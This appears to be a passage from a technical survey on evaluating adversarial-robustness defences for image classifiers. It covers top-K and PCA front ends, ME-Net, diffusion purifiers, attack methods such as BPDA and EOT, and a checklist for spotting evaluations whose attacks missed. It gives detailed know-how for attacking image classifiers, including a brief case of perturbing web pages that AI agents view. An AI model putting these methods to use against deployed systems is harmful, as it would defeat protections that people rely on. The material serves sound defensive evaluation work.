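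Bakiskan and colleagues also tried averaging gradients against the sparse coding front end, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This negative result is in doubt because they used 40 points within one attack step of the current picture, while the attack on k-winners-take-all used 20,000 points spread across the budget.

Even a perfect average of gradients leaves out the jumps between plateaus, because each gradient describes the slope on only one plateau. On a staircase, for example, every gradient is zero, so their average is zero too. An attacker can include the jumps by comparing the loss at many random points and moving towards those where it is higher. In the three-pixel example, the slope of the averaged score is about (1, 3.6, −3.2). The signs are the same as before, but the entries for pixels 2 and 3 are much larger in magnitude because they include the gain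 from swapping one pixel for the other.

It is not entirely clear which method Tramèr and colleagues used. Their text describes a black-box attack that estimates gradients from differences in the loss, but their formula averages gradients.

Estimating the gradient by comparing losses works only if the test changes to the image are likely to alter the rounded coefficients. One attack on the sparse coding front end changed a single pixel at a time, which rarely alters a rounded coefficient, and it succeeded on only 7% of a sample of photographs, compared with 100% for an undefended network. Random changes to all pixels at once are much more likely to alter one.

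### Hard selection in newer networks

The attacks above date from 2018 to 2021, but the same problem has appeared in newer networks, which contain many hard selections and thresholds. Spiking neural networks, whose units fire only when their input passes a threshold, depend on a substitute gradient even for training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking them with the substitute used in training can make them seem more robust than they are. Its evaluation tries several substitutes on each input until one succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) instead adapts the substitute to each unit's internal state.

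Units close to their threshold seem to matter most, just as coefficients close to the cut-off do in a top-K front end. The training method in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduced the number of such units by 40% and improved measured robustness, but it also made gradients sparser, so some of the improvement could come from weaker attacks.

An attack can also target the selection directly. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router chooses which of several sub-networks processes each input. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studied a video classifier whose router picks a single expert. Ordinary PGD on the router left accuracy above 42%. An attack adapted to the router was nearly 20% stronger, and one that also steered inputs towards the least confident expert was nearly 24% stronger. An attacker of a top-K front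 end could similarly aim for a particular support instead of waiting for a useful swap.

For language models, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that inserting layers that keep only a few features blocked most attacks transferred from the unmodified model. It focused on these transferred attacks rather than on attacks computed through the inserted layers.

Gradients developed for training networks with top-K layers might serve attackers better than the crude choice between T and 2T. The operator in *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) gives each item a weight between 0 and 1, and approaches hard selection as a temperature falls towards zero. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues smooth the selection in a way that can give exactly the same result as hard selection if the smoothing is weak enough. *Shiva-DiT* (2026) uses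 hard selection on the forward pass and a smooth model of it on the backward pass, as BPDA does, and describes its gradient estimate as biased.

Training can sometimes do without gradients for unselected items. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026), for example, sends none to items just outside its top five, partly on the expectation that the selected set will rarely change between training steps. An attacker cannot rely on the set staying fixed, since changing it may be the most effective attack. A smoothed selection, used as the backward pass in BPDA, would give each dropped coefficient a gradient that depends on how close it is to entering the support. Nobody appears to have tried this against a top-K front end.

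## Do other input transformations mislead attacks in the same way?

A top-K front end misleads an attacker because the perturbation can change which coefficients it keeps. Other transformations also keep only part of the picture, but which part may depend on something other than the perturbation. Principal component analysis (PCA) fixes that choice once, from the training pictures. Some defences drop pixels at random. Diffusion purifiers add noise to the picture and use a neural network to rebuild it, so what survives depends on the network's training and on the noise.

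| What decides the kept part | Example | Can the perturbation change it? | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training pictures | PCA | No | Project once |
| The picture itself | Top-K front end | Yes | Recompute the support at each step |
| Chance | Random pixel dropping | No | Average over many random draws |
| A trained network and chance | Diffusion purifier | Yes | Follow the gradient through every step, and average over draws |

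### A subspace fixed in advance

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, used PCA as a defence. They found the k directions along which the training pictures varied most, projected every training picture onto them and trained a new classifier on the result. They projected new pictures in the same way before classifying them.

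The projection P is the same for every picture, attacked or not, so swapped coefficients never contribute to the change in score. An attacker who replaces w with Pw has fully accounted for the defence.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on a linear SVM that sorts MNIST digits into ten classes. Their budget limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). At a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 99% of digits against the undefended SVM. With k = 80, an attacker who knew about the projection succeeded on 19.75%, and one who did not know about it succeeded on 2%.

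The uninformed attacker in this experiment knows less than a semi-white-box attacker. Bhagoji and colleagues gave this attacker the original SVM, trained without the projection, but not the new SVM's weights, w. An attacker who had w could ignore the projection without weakening the attack, because an SVM trained on projected pictures has no weight outside the subspace, so Pw equals w.

For a linear classifier and this norm, the informed attack finds the smallest successful perturbation exactly, except that it ignores the fact that pixels can't go beyond black or white. The remaining protection is therefore real, and it comes from the new weights. To change the answer of a two-class linear classifier, an attacker has to move the picture at least |score|/‖w‖₂. Suppose the picture has a coefficient of 2 in one direction, where the weight is 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.2 in another, where the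 weight is 5. Each direction adds 1 to the score, so the score is 2 and the distance is 2/√(0.5² + 5²), or about 0.4. If the classifier ignores the second direction, the score drops to 1, but the distance rises to 1/0.5 = 2.

The original SVM had this weakness. It gave large weights to many directions in which the digits hardly varied, because a small coefficient has little effect on the classification unless its weight is large. Keeping only 80 directions lowered accuracy on unattacked digits from 91.5% to 90.64% but raised the budget the attack needed to fool the SVM on half of the digits from 0.16 to 0.95.

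Bhagoji and colleagues also tried shrinking the less variable directions instead of deleting them. On a small neural network with a budget of 1.0, this reduced the success rate of a one-step gradient attack from 41.42% to 17.06%, while PCA reduced it to 16.7%. A front end can therefore provide this kind of protection without confining the image to a subspace.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested the PCA defence on neural networks. They trained 26 networks with Bhagoji and colleagues' two-hidden-layer design, each using between 9 and 784 directions, and measured the average ℓ2 perturbation a white-box attacker needed to produce a chosen wrong answer. The most robust network used 25 directions and required a perturbation nearly three times as large as that required by the network using all 784.

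But even without a defence, almost any convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, was harder to fool than this. An unprotected one was also more accurate, at 99.5%. Carlini and Wagner then tried PCA with a convolutional network, projecting each digit and turning the result back into pixels, but this made the network no more robust. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found only a marginal gain with this type of network. PCA seems to have corrected a weakness that is greater in SVMs and fully connected networks than in convolutional ones.

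Some of that weakness may be specific to MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced the least variable directions to the border pixels, which are nearly always black. Typical attacks brighten these pixels slightly, so attacked digits have unusually large coefficients in those directions. On CIFAR-10, they found no such difference between clean and attacked photographs.

### A subspace that depends on the picture

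Bafna and colleagues (2018) proposed a top-K front end that keeps the largest coefficients of a picture's discrete cosine transform, reconstructs the picture from them, and repeats both steps several times. It is designed for a different kind of attacker, who can change only a few pixels (the ℓ0 norm counts them) but can change each by any amount.

Spread-out basis vectors help against an attacker who can change only a few pixels. Changing one pixel by 1 moves a coefficient by that pixel's entry in the basis vector. In a cosine transform of a whole 28-by-28 picture, no entry is larger than 2/28, so changing 15 pixels can move a coefficient by at most about 1.07. The finest Haar wavelets have four entries of ±1/2, so changing four pixels can move a coefficient by 2. Localised vectors are better only when the attacker can change every pixel a little.

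Bafna and colleagues tested the defence with adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker changed 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues thought this unlikely, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a digit differently.

They then treated the front end and classifier as a single differentiable function and ran an existing few-pixel attack on it. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended network, so the front end had added no measurable robustness.

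The gradient in this attack passes through whichever coefficients the front end currently keeps, so the attacker updates the support at every step. In Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' experiments on digits, attacks using this exact gradient were usually weaker than attacks using the identity in its place. Tramèr and colleagues did not compare the two, so the identity might have worked even better here. The attacker probably benefited from being able to change a pixel by any amount, since a large change can move a coefficient well past the cut-off and a tight limit on the change would prevent that.

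JPEG compression also removes different coefficients from different pictures. It applies the cosine transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step, so any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. It rounds each coefficient separately, so changing one cannot remove another, as it can in a top-K front end. The rounding gives the attacker a gradient of zero, but BPDA with the identity still works fairly well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why with a comparison of several transformations, in which JPEG and simple blurring filters left clean pictures largely unchanged.

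### A random subspace

If a front end chooses its subspace at random for each image, even an attacker who knows the whole method cannot predict the next choice, so a perturbation designed for one draw may fail on the next.

The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker runs the defence n times on the current picture, with random choices r₁, …, r_n, and averages the gradients:

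∇ₓ E[loss] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ loss(x, r_i).

The attack on k-winners-take-all also averaged gradients, but over noise that the attacker had added. EOT averages over the defence's own randomness.

For example, suppose a front end drops one of three pixels at random, with equal probability. The classifier's weights are (1, 1, 3), and the attacker wants to lower the score by changing each pixel by at most 0.1. If the attacker uses a single draw that drops pixel 3, the gradient is (1, 1, 0), so the attacker darkens only the first two pixels. Each pixel has a two-thirds chance of surviving the next draw, so this lowers the score by an average of 0.13. The average gradient over all three draws is (2/3, 2/3, 2). An attacker who uses it darkens all three pixels and lowers the score by an average of 0.33.

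The attacker who looked at one draw aimed at the wrong subspace, but this problem is easier to solve than the one a top-K front end creates. The perturbation cannot influence which pixel the random front end drops, so the attacker only needs to average over more draws.

ME-Net (Yang and colleagues, 2019) combines random and input-dependent selection. It drops a large share of the pixels at random, treats the result as a matrix with missing entries, and estimates a low-rank matrix from it. A few patterns of rows and columns can describe a low-rank matrix. The main version keeps only the patterns with large singular values, much as a top-K front end keeps large coefficients, but it computes the patterns from the picture.

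Yang and colleagues tested ME-Net fairly thoroughly, including with BPDA and the identity. They also designed an attack that projected the BPDA gradient onto a low-rank subspace to concentrate on the picture's global structure, but it was significantly weaker than plain BPDA. Like the one-shot projected attack, it lost strength because it used knowledge of the defence to narrow the perturbation.

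Their BPDA attack did not average over the random masks at each step. Yang and colleagues had used random restarts, but these only repeat the attack with gradients that are just as noisy. Tramèr and colleagues added EOT with 40 masks per step and got the following accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 35% | 50% |
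| BPDA with EOT | 15% | 32% |

Adversarial training without ME-Net gives the same type of network more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was probably too weak, as it was for k-winners-take-all.

They also checked whether ME-Net's output resembled the original picture, as BPDA with the identity assumes, and found that it was roughly the same as the masked picture instead, so the low-rank step changed very little. The identity may have worked anyway because a front end that drops each pixel with probability p multiplies the picture by 1 − p on average, and the gradient of that operation has the same direction as the identity's. Sending the gradient through the actual mask made the attack slightly weaker.

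To find out where the remaining 15% came from, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the classifier on its own. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. Training on masked and reconstructed pictures had apparently made the classifier a little more robust, so much of the remaining accuracy probably does not depend on the front end. They left open whether a stronger attack could break this classifier. A version of ME-Net with a different reconstruction method kept 13% accuracy under the same attack.

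An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker averages. A defence called mixup inference blends each picture with randomly selected ones and averages the network's outputs over several blends. The original makes up 60% of each blend. Its designers attacked the defence by running PGD several times and averaging the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed the gradient through all the blends at each step. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

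Guo and colleagues (2018) had proposed defences similar to ME-Net for larger photographs. One keeps a random selection of pixels and fills in the rest by minimising total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Another, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from similar patches in a library of clean photographs. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier after quilting, but the attacker can still influence which patches the front end selects. Athalye and colleagues broke these defences by combining BPDA and EOT. Tramèr and colleagues first doubted ME-Net because it resembled broken defences like these.

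### A learned projection

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses one as a front end. It first adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's perturbation without hiding what the image shows. The network then removes the noise in many small steps. Researchers often describe this as projecting the image onto the manifold of natural images, a curved surface that contains all realistic images and takes the place of the flat subspace in a top-K front end.

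Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 8/255, but they used an approximate gradient. An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks were the most effective against diffusion-based purification. They recommended PGD with full gradients and EOT, which reduced the estimate to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) got 45.83% with a similar attack, using gradient checkpointing to save memory by storing a few intermediate results and recomputing the others when needed.

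BPDA with the identity is less effective against DiffPure than PGD with the full gradient. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that DiffPure's average accuracy was 70.74% under BPDA and 52.73% under PGD. The likely reason, given in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, is that diffusion purifiers considerably alter even clean images.

Even attacks meant to use exact gradients can contain mistakes. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several in earlier code. In some cases, rounding could make the network run at slightly different time steps on the forward and backward passes. The most serious mistake involved MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input picture only to guide the denoising. The attacker's influence passes entirely through this guidance, and the original evaluation did not compute the gradient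 through it. The reported accuracy was 92.67%, but with the correct gradient it was 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

An attack can also stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested diffusion purifiers on web pages that AI agents view as images, with exact gradients through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 percentage points and another's by 2.5. The test used only 20 pages, so the 15-point drop is imprecise, with an interval from 2.5 to 30 points.

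### One purification or many?

Because a purifier is random, it may classify the same attacked picture correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Its measured accuracy therefore depends on how many purifications the evaluator runs and how the evaluator combines the results. Recent estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8/255, are:

| Evaluation | How the evaluator counts | Accuracy |
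|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over 10 purifications | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 10 must be correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote over 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All 10 must be correct | 17.19% |

The evaluations used different settings and only 512 or 256 pictures, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The strictest counting rule is appropriate when an attacker can keep resubmitting the same picture and needs to succeed only once, for example to log in to an account. If each purification of a picture had an independent 10% chance of failure, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of attacked pictures fooled DiffPure on some purifications but not on others.

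This rule also counts the defence's own random errors. Without an attack, DiffPure classified only 76.56% of Wang and colleagues' pictures correctly on all ten purifications, although its average accuracy was 90.98%. An accuracy of 22.66% should therefore be compared with 76.56% rather than 90.98%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that an attack can look stronger than it is if the evaluator stops at the first purification that fails. They prefer to average the network's outputs over many purifications, which makes the defence nearly deterministic. Averaging over 50 purifications instead of using one raised DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 89.00% to 93.33%, but lowered its accuracy under their attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. Their attack had apparently shifted the average output towards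 the wrong answer on many pictures, while a single random purification sometimes still led to the right answer. Under an earlier, weaker attack, averaging raised accuracy from 55.49% to 61.57%.

A purifier can also make a robust classifier less accurate under attack. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier that had 60.0% accuracy under attack on its own. With DiffPure, the classifier's average accuracy under the strongest attack was 51.75%, and it classified about 35% of pictures correctly on all ten purifications.

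### Can averaging fail?

EOT works well when different random draws have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues argue that diffusion purifiers often don't meet this condition. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the score by 2 per unit of brightness in 60% of purifications and lowers it by 3 per unit in the other 40%. The average gradient for that pixel is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so an attacker who follows it leaves the pixel unchanged. An attacker who ignores the smaller group and darkens the pixel lowers the score in 60% of purifications.

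They proved a more general version of this for two groups of purifications whose loss functions each have a single peak. If the peaks are far enough apart, an attack on the average is less effective than an attack on one of the groups. Their attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives these more weight when it averages the gradients. It reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, about ten points lower than its accuracy under PGD with ordinary EOT.

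Kassis and colleagues dispute the benefit of the selective attack. When they ran it with their corrected gradients and a majority vote, accuracy was 38.28%, compared with 39.45% under the standard attack, a difference of three images out of 256. On another purifier, which uses the input to guide the denoising, the selective attack was clearly worse, leaving accuracy at 25.39%, compared with 16.8% under the standard attack.

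However, under the rule that all ten purifications must be correct, the selective attack did better on DiffPure, reducing accuracy to 10.16% instead of 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but 18 pictures is a large difference to explain that way. The selective attack may be good at finding pictures that fail occasionally without being any better at changing the majority vote. An evaluator with the computing time should run both attacks.

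### Is a diffusion purifier really a projection?

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion purifiers move attacked pictures further from the originals, whereas a projection onto nearby natural pictures should bring them closer. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean picture grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. The effect of the purifier's own noise on the output was about 170 times that of varying the input within the range of an attack.

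They then fixed the noise, so every input went through the same sequence of random numbers. The purifier now shrank a cloud of pictures around a clean one from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. It shrank changes that led away from the manifold and largely preserved changes along it. P does something similar to a perturbation, but the purifier shrinks the unwanted part instead of deleting it, and the directions it preserves can vary from one picture to another.

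The subspace picture is therefore a reasonable approximation for a single purification with fixed noise. In normal use, the noise changes each time, so the comparison with a top-K front end is only an analogy. A purifier has no list of kept coefficients for the attacker to recompute, and no cut-off between kept and dropped coefficients from which to calculate a support gap. But the attacker can still aim in the wrong direction. Yuezhang and Wei found that the robustness due to randomness depends on the angle between the attacker's perturbation and the best perturbation for the noise used in the test, and that EOT does not remove this problem.

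*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed the randomness by telling the attacker what the noise would be, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8%. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers depend on randomness to evade effective attacks and cannot remove perturbations. The second claim is too strong, given how much Yuezhang and Wei's pictures converged when the noise was fixed. The 16.8% is better treated as evidence of how much protection the purifier gives without its randomness. It does not estimate accuracy in use, because a defender can draw fresh noise for each picture and keep it secret, as Kerckhoffs' principle allows.

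Kassis and colleagues object to the idea of a projection for another reason. They argue that an attack with exact gradients steers the purifier towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker does this by changing the input, and the network responds differently at each step. Its weights stay fixed, although the theorem describes the attacker as optimising the purifier's parameters. Similarly, an attack on a top-K front end can deliberately cause a useful swap in the support. The theorem does not establish how far the attacker can steer the purifier within a given budget, so that evidence has to come from experiments.

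One experiment replaced the usual limit on the change to each pixel with a limit on a measure of visual similarity, and optimised filters that spread the changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. These broad changes are harder to hide with the purifier's noise. In the four-pixel example, the attacker similarly got past the front end by brightening the whole picture. The filter attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This figure is not comparable with the results for a budget of 8/255, because the attack can change individual pixels by more than that.

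*TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two standard diffusion purifiers and measured 0.0% accuracy for both. The new purifier it proposed was substantially more robust under the same attack, but the team that designed it also ran the test, and the attack was built for older purifiers.

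## How can an evaluator tell a robust defence from an attack that missed?

An evaluator who reports high accuracy under attack has to show that the attacks would have found adversarial examples if there were any. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare such a report to a proof, which a reader can reject because of a mistake without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that a flaw in an evaluation is likewise reason enough to distrust its result, even if nobody has broken the defence.

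### A test procedure

The steps below are for defences that keep only part of the picture, such as a top-K front end.

1. Attack the front end and the classifier together. A perturbation designed for the classifier alone may lie mostly in coefficients that the front end removes. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, JPEG compression left accuracy on web pages at 40% when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker ran the compression at every step and used BPDA to get a gradient, accuracy fell to 8.3%. The sample was small, but the intervals around the two figures do not overlap.

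2. Recompute the support at every step, starting both from the clean picture and from the semi-white-box perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues warn against loss functions that are not consistent, meaning that an attack can maximise them perfectly and still fail. The one-shot attacker's objective, w·Pe, has this fault. In the three-pixel picture (1, 0.5, 0.45) with weights (1, 1, 3), the attacker optimised it exactly and the score moved the wrong way.

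3. Repeat the attack with several backward passes, including the exact projection, the identity and a version that covers coefficients just outside the support. The strongest choice has varied between defences, and even between settings of one defence.

4. Use many steps and random starts, and keep any altered picture that fools the classifier along the way. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a defence that combines several networks through an error-correcting code, with a reported accuracy of 57%. Repairing the loss function took accuracy below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong categories in turn, used five random starts for each and accepted a success at any step, which took it below 5%.

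5. Add attacks that do not use gradients. They compare the defence's real outputs before and after a change, so they can detect a useful swap in the support that the gradient does not include. Several variants of PGD are no substitute. One evaluation that Tramèr and colleagues criticised used three attacks that were nearly the same, each with only 10 steps.

6. Make perturbations for a version of the defence with a larger K, and try them on the real one. These perturbations also push on coefficients that the real front end currently drops.

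7. Count a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it. If three attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the accuracy under all three could be anywhere from 60% down to zero, depending on how much their successes overlap. Check each success by running the altered picture through the unmodified defence and confirming that it is within the budget.

No fixed number of steps or restarts is enough for every defence, so a practical rule is to increase both until accuracy stops falling. For one defence, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used 10 restarts, and accuracy fell by only a further 1%. This was partly why they thought their estimate was close, along with the simplicity of the defence and of their attack. The evaluation of the sparse coding front end did not meet this standard, because accuracy was still falling between 10 and 100 restarts. We can't tell from the 1,000-step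 run on the same front end whether longer runs help, because Bakiskan and colleagues also halved the step size and used a single start.

### Attacks that do not use the defence's own gradient

Decision-based attacks use only the classifier's final answer. A typical one starts from a picture the classifier puts in a different category and moves it towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Bakiskan and colleagues ran two such attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured the average ℓ2 size of the resulting perturbations. They also ran a gradient attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6.

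| | Undefended | Adversarial training | Sparse coding front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, average perturbation | 0.11 | 0.88 | 3.04 |
| HopSkipJump attack, average perturbation | 0.31 | 2.08 | 3.43 |
| Accuracy with no attack | 92.66% | 79.41% | 85.45% |
| Accuracy under gradient attack | 0% | 52.09% | 60.47% |

The boundary attack suggests that the front end is more than three times as hard to fool as adversarial training. But the gradient attack, within a budget of 0.6, broke 34% of the pictures that the adversarially trained network had classified correctly and 29% of those that the front end had. The other pictures might be much harder to attack through the front end, but the boundary attack may also have stopped far from the smallest successful perturbation.

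HopSkipJump found perturbations almost three times as large as the boundary attack did even on the undefended network, so it was not finding the smallest ones. Tramèr and colleagues note that decision-based attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge. An evaluator therefore has to check that a gradient-free attack has converged too, because a large average perturbation is otherwise weak evidence of robustness.

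The idea of attacking a version with a larger K comes from an exercise that Tramèr and colleagues set their readers. They asked, but did not test, whether perturbations made for a less sparse k-winners-take-all network would also work on a sparser one, as a similar method had against an earlier defence.

For a linear classifier behind a top-K front end, the attacker can leave the weights w unchanged and compute the one-shot perturbation as if the front end kept K′ coefficients. Setting K′ = K gives the one-shot projected attack, and setting K′ = N gives the semi-white-box attack. Values in between include coefficients that might enter the support while leaving out most of those that never will. Each value of K′ requires only one extra projection, but nobody appears to have tried this.

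With a deep network, the attacker should change K but keep the same trained weights. Perturbations transfer best between nearly identical models, and two networks trained separately can differ a lot internally even with the same design. Tramèr and colleagues add that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a defence with a claimed accuracy of only 40% is robust.

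### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradients of little use to an attacker, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. They list symptoms for evaluators to look for in the results.

One sign that a white-box attack missed is that it does less damage than an attack that uses less knowledge of the defence. For a top-K front end, the usual comparison is with the semi-white-box attack, and the likely cause is that the white-box attack targeted the wrong subspace. Average accuracy can hide this. If the white-box attack breaks 5% of pictures and the semi-white-box attack breaks 2%, the white-box attack looks stronger, as expected, but some of that 2% may be pictures on which it failed. The evaluator should list those pictures, because on each one the white-box attack missed a perturbation that works.

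An adaptive attack is also suspicious if it does barely better than one that ignores the defence. Mixup inference had 63.4% accuracy against an attack that ignored its blending and about 57% against its designers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues thought an attack suited to the defence should have lowered accuracy further. The appendix of the Mixup inference paper described a sensible attack, which averaged gradients over many blends, but the released code computed separate perturbations and then averaged those. The corrected attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%.

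An adaptive attack should gain less from knowing the support as K, the number of coefficients the front end keeps, increases. A small gain may therefore be the most the attack can achieve at K/N = 50%, but the same gain at 2% needs an explanation.

Accuracy should also fall to almost nothing at very large budgets. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must then give all of them the same answer, so with ten equally common categories its true accuracy cannot be above 10%. The defence based on error-correcting codes was reported to be nearly 40% accurate at this budget. Its designers thought the fall in accuracy as the budget grew showed that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite and found a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the code.

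With a top-K front end, accuracy under the one-shot attack can rise with the budget, because some swaps help the classifier. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot rise, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. An evaluator can correct the graph by counting a success at one budget as a success at all larger ones. Plotting the uncorrected graph first is useful, though, because a rise in it shows that the attack is weak.

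If extra steps do not help, the attack may have converged or it may be stuck. When an attack converges, the loss usually climbs and levels off, and runs from different starting points end at similar values. Against k-winners-take-all, the loss instead jumped up and down throughout the run. An attack on a top-K front end can also settle on the best perturbation for one support while a much better one exists for another. The loss still climbs and levels off in that case, so the evaluator should restart from perturbations that lead to different supports.

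A large gap in an attack's success rate between loss functions can be a sign of a programming mistake. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one evaluation because PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with one loss function and over 32% with another, when the choice normally changes the result by a few percentage points at most. The code had left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The sparse coding front end had no such gap, with 37.33% accuracy under one loss and 37.35% under the other.

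Athalye and colleagues also list other signs. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or a search through 100,000 or more random points may find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. They caution that the list may not cover every case. For example, the sparse coding front end passed the large-budget check, but its measured accuracy still fell by several points when its designers added restarts.

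### What to record during an attack

No published test of a top-K front end seems to record how the support affects the score at each step. The log proposed here is new and untested.

After each step, the evaluator counts the coefficients that the old and new supports share. The evaluator then runs the classifier twice on the altered picture, first with the front end fixed to the old support and then with the support selected as usual. The first run gives the score the attacker was aiming for, and any difference between the two scores comes from the change of support. This also works for a deep network, where comparing the gradient's prediction with the real score would mix the effect of the support change with that of the ReLUs.

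For the one-shot attack on the picture (1, 0.5, 0.45), where the attacker wants a low score, the log would be:

| Weights | Coefficients shared | Score with old support | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | 1 of 2 | 1.3 | 2.25 |
| (1, 1, −3) | 1 of 2 | 1.3 | −0.45 |

The overlap is the same in both rows, so it cannot identify the miss without the scores.

If an attack fails and the score ends up worse for the attacker than it would have been with the old support, the failure should not count as evidence that the picture is robust. It would be useful to publish the share of supposedly robust pictures that fall in this group. The failure is more informative if the support never changed and the classifier is linear. The one-shot attack is optimal for a fixed support, so no perturbation that preserves the support can succeed, though one that changes it still might.

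### Planting adversarial examples

Warning signs depend on something looking odd. Zimmermann and colleagues developed a more direct check, the binarization test, which gives the attack a problem that has a known solution. For each test picture, the evaluator does the following:

1. Choose random points well inside the budget, and others exactly at its limit.
2. Run them all through the defence, up to but not including the network's last layer, and record the outputs.
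3. Train a new last layer that gives one answer for the clean picture and the inner points and another for the points at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-category classifier, starting from the clean picture.

The points at the limit are within the budget and get a different answer from the clean picture, so adversarial examples certainly exist. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also measure how often random guessing succeeds with about the same number of tries. If the attack does little better than guessing, a high score is not evidence that the attack is strong.

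They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11. Nobody had previously broken two of those 11, a training method and a detector of adversarial examples. The low scores led the team to look for faults.

| Defence | Attack | Test score | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Original | 0.04 | 60.15% |
| Training method | Corrected | 1.00 | 1% or less |
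| Detector | Original | 0.26 and 0.63 | 99% |
| Detector | Corrected | 0.99 | Below 12% |

The original attack on the training method let some of the network's internal statistics change as it ran. Holding them constant and running 75 steps instead of 20 broke the defence. The detector has two scores because its test has two versions. The attack must find planted examples that the detector misses in one version, and planted examples that it catches in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but is unlikely to pass both.

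The test would need a similar adaptation for a top-K front end. If all the planted examples have the same support as the clean picture, a one-shot attack can find them and pass the test. The evaluator could run one version whose planted examples keep the support and another whose planted examples change it, redrawing random points until they meet the condition. Zimmermann and colleagues redraw points this way for detectors. They encourage designers of unusual defences to build their own versions of the test, but nobody appears to have built one for a top-K front end.

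The three-pixel picture (1, 0.5, 0.35) illustrates the second version. With K = 2, the front end turns this clean picture into (1, 0.5, 0). A budget of 0.1 lets us plant the altered picture (1, 0.4, 0.45), which the front end turns into (1, 0, 0.45). A new last layer that subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 3 gives −0.5 for the clean picture and 0.45 for the planted one, so a threshold of zero separates them.

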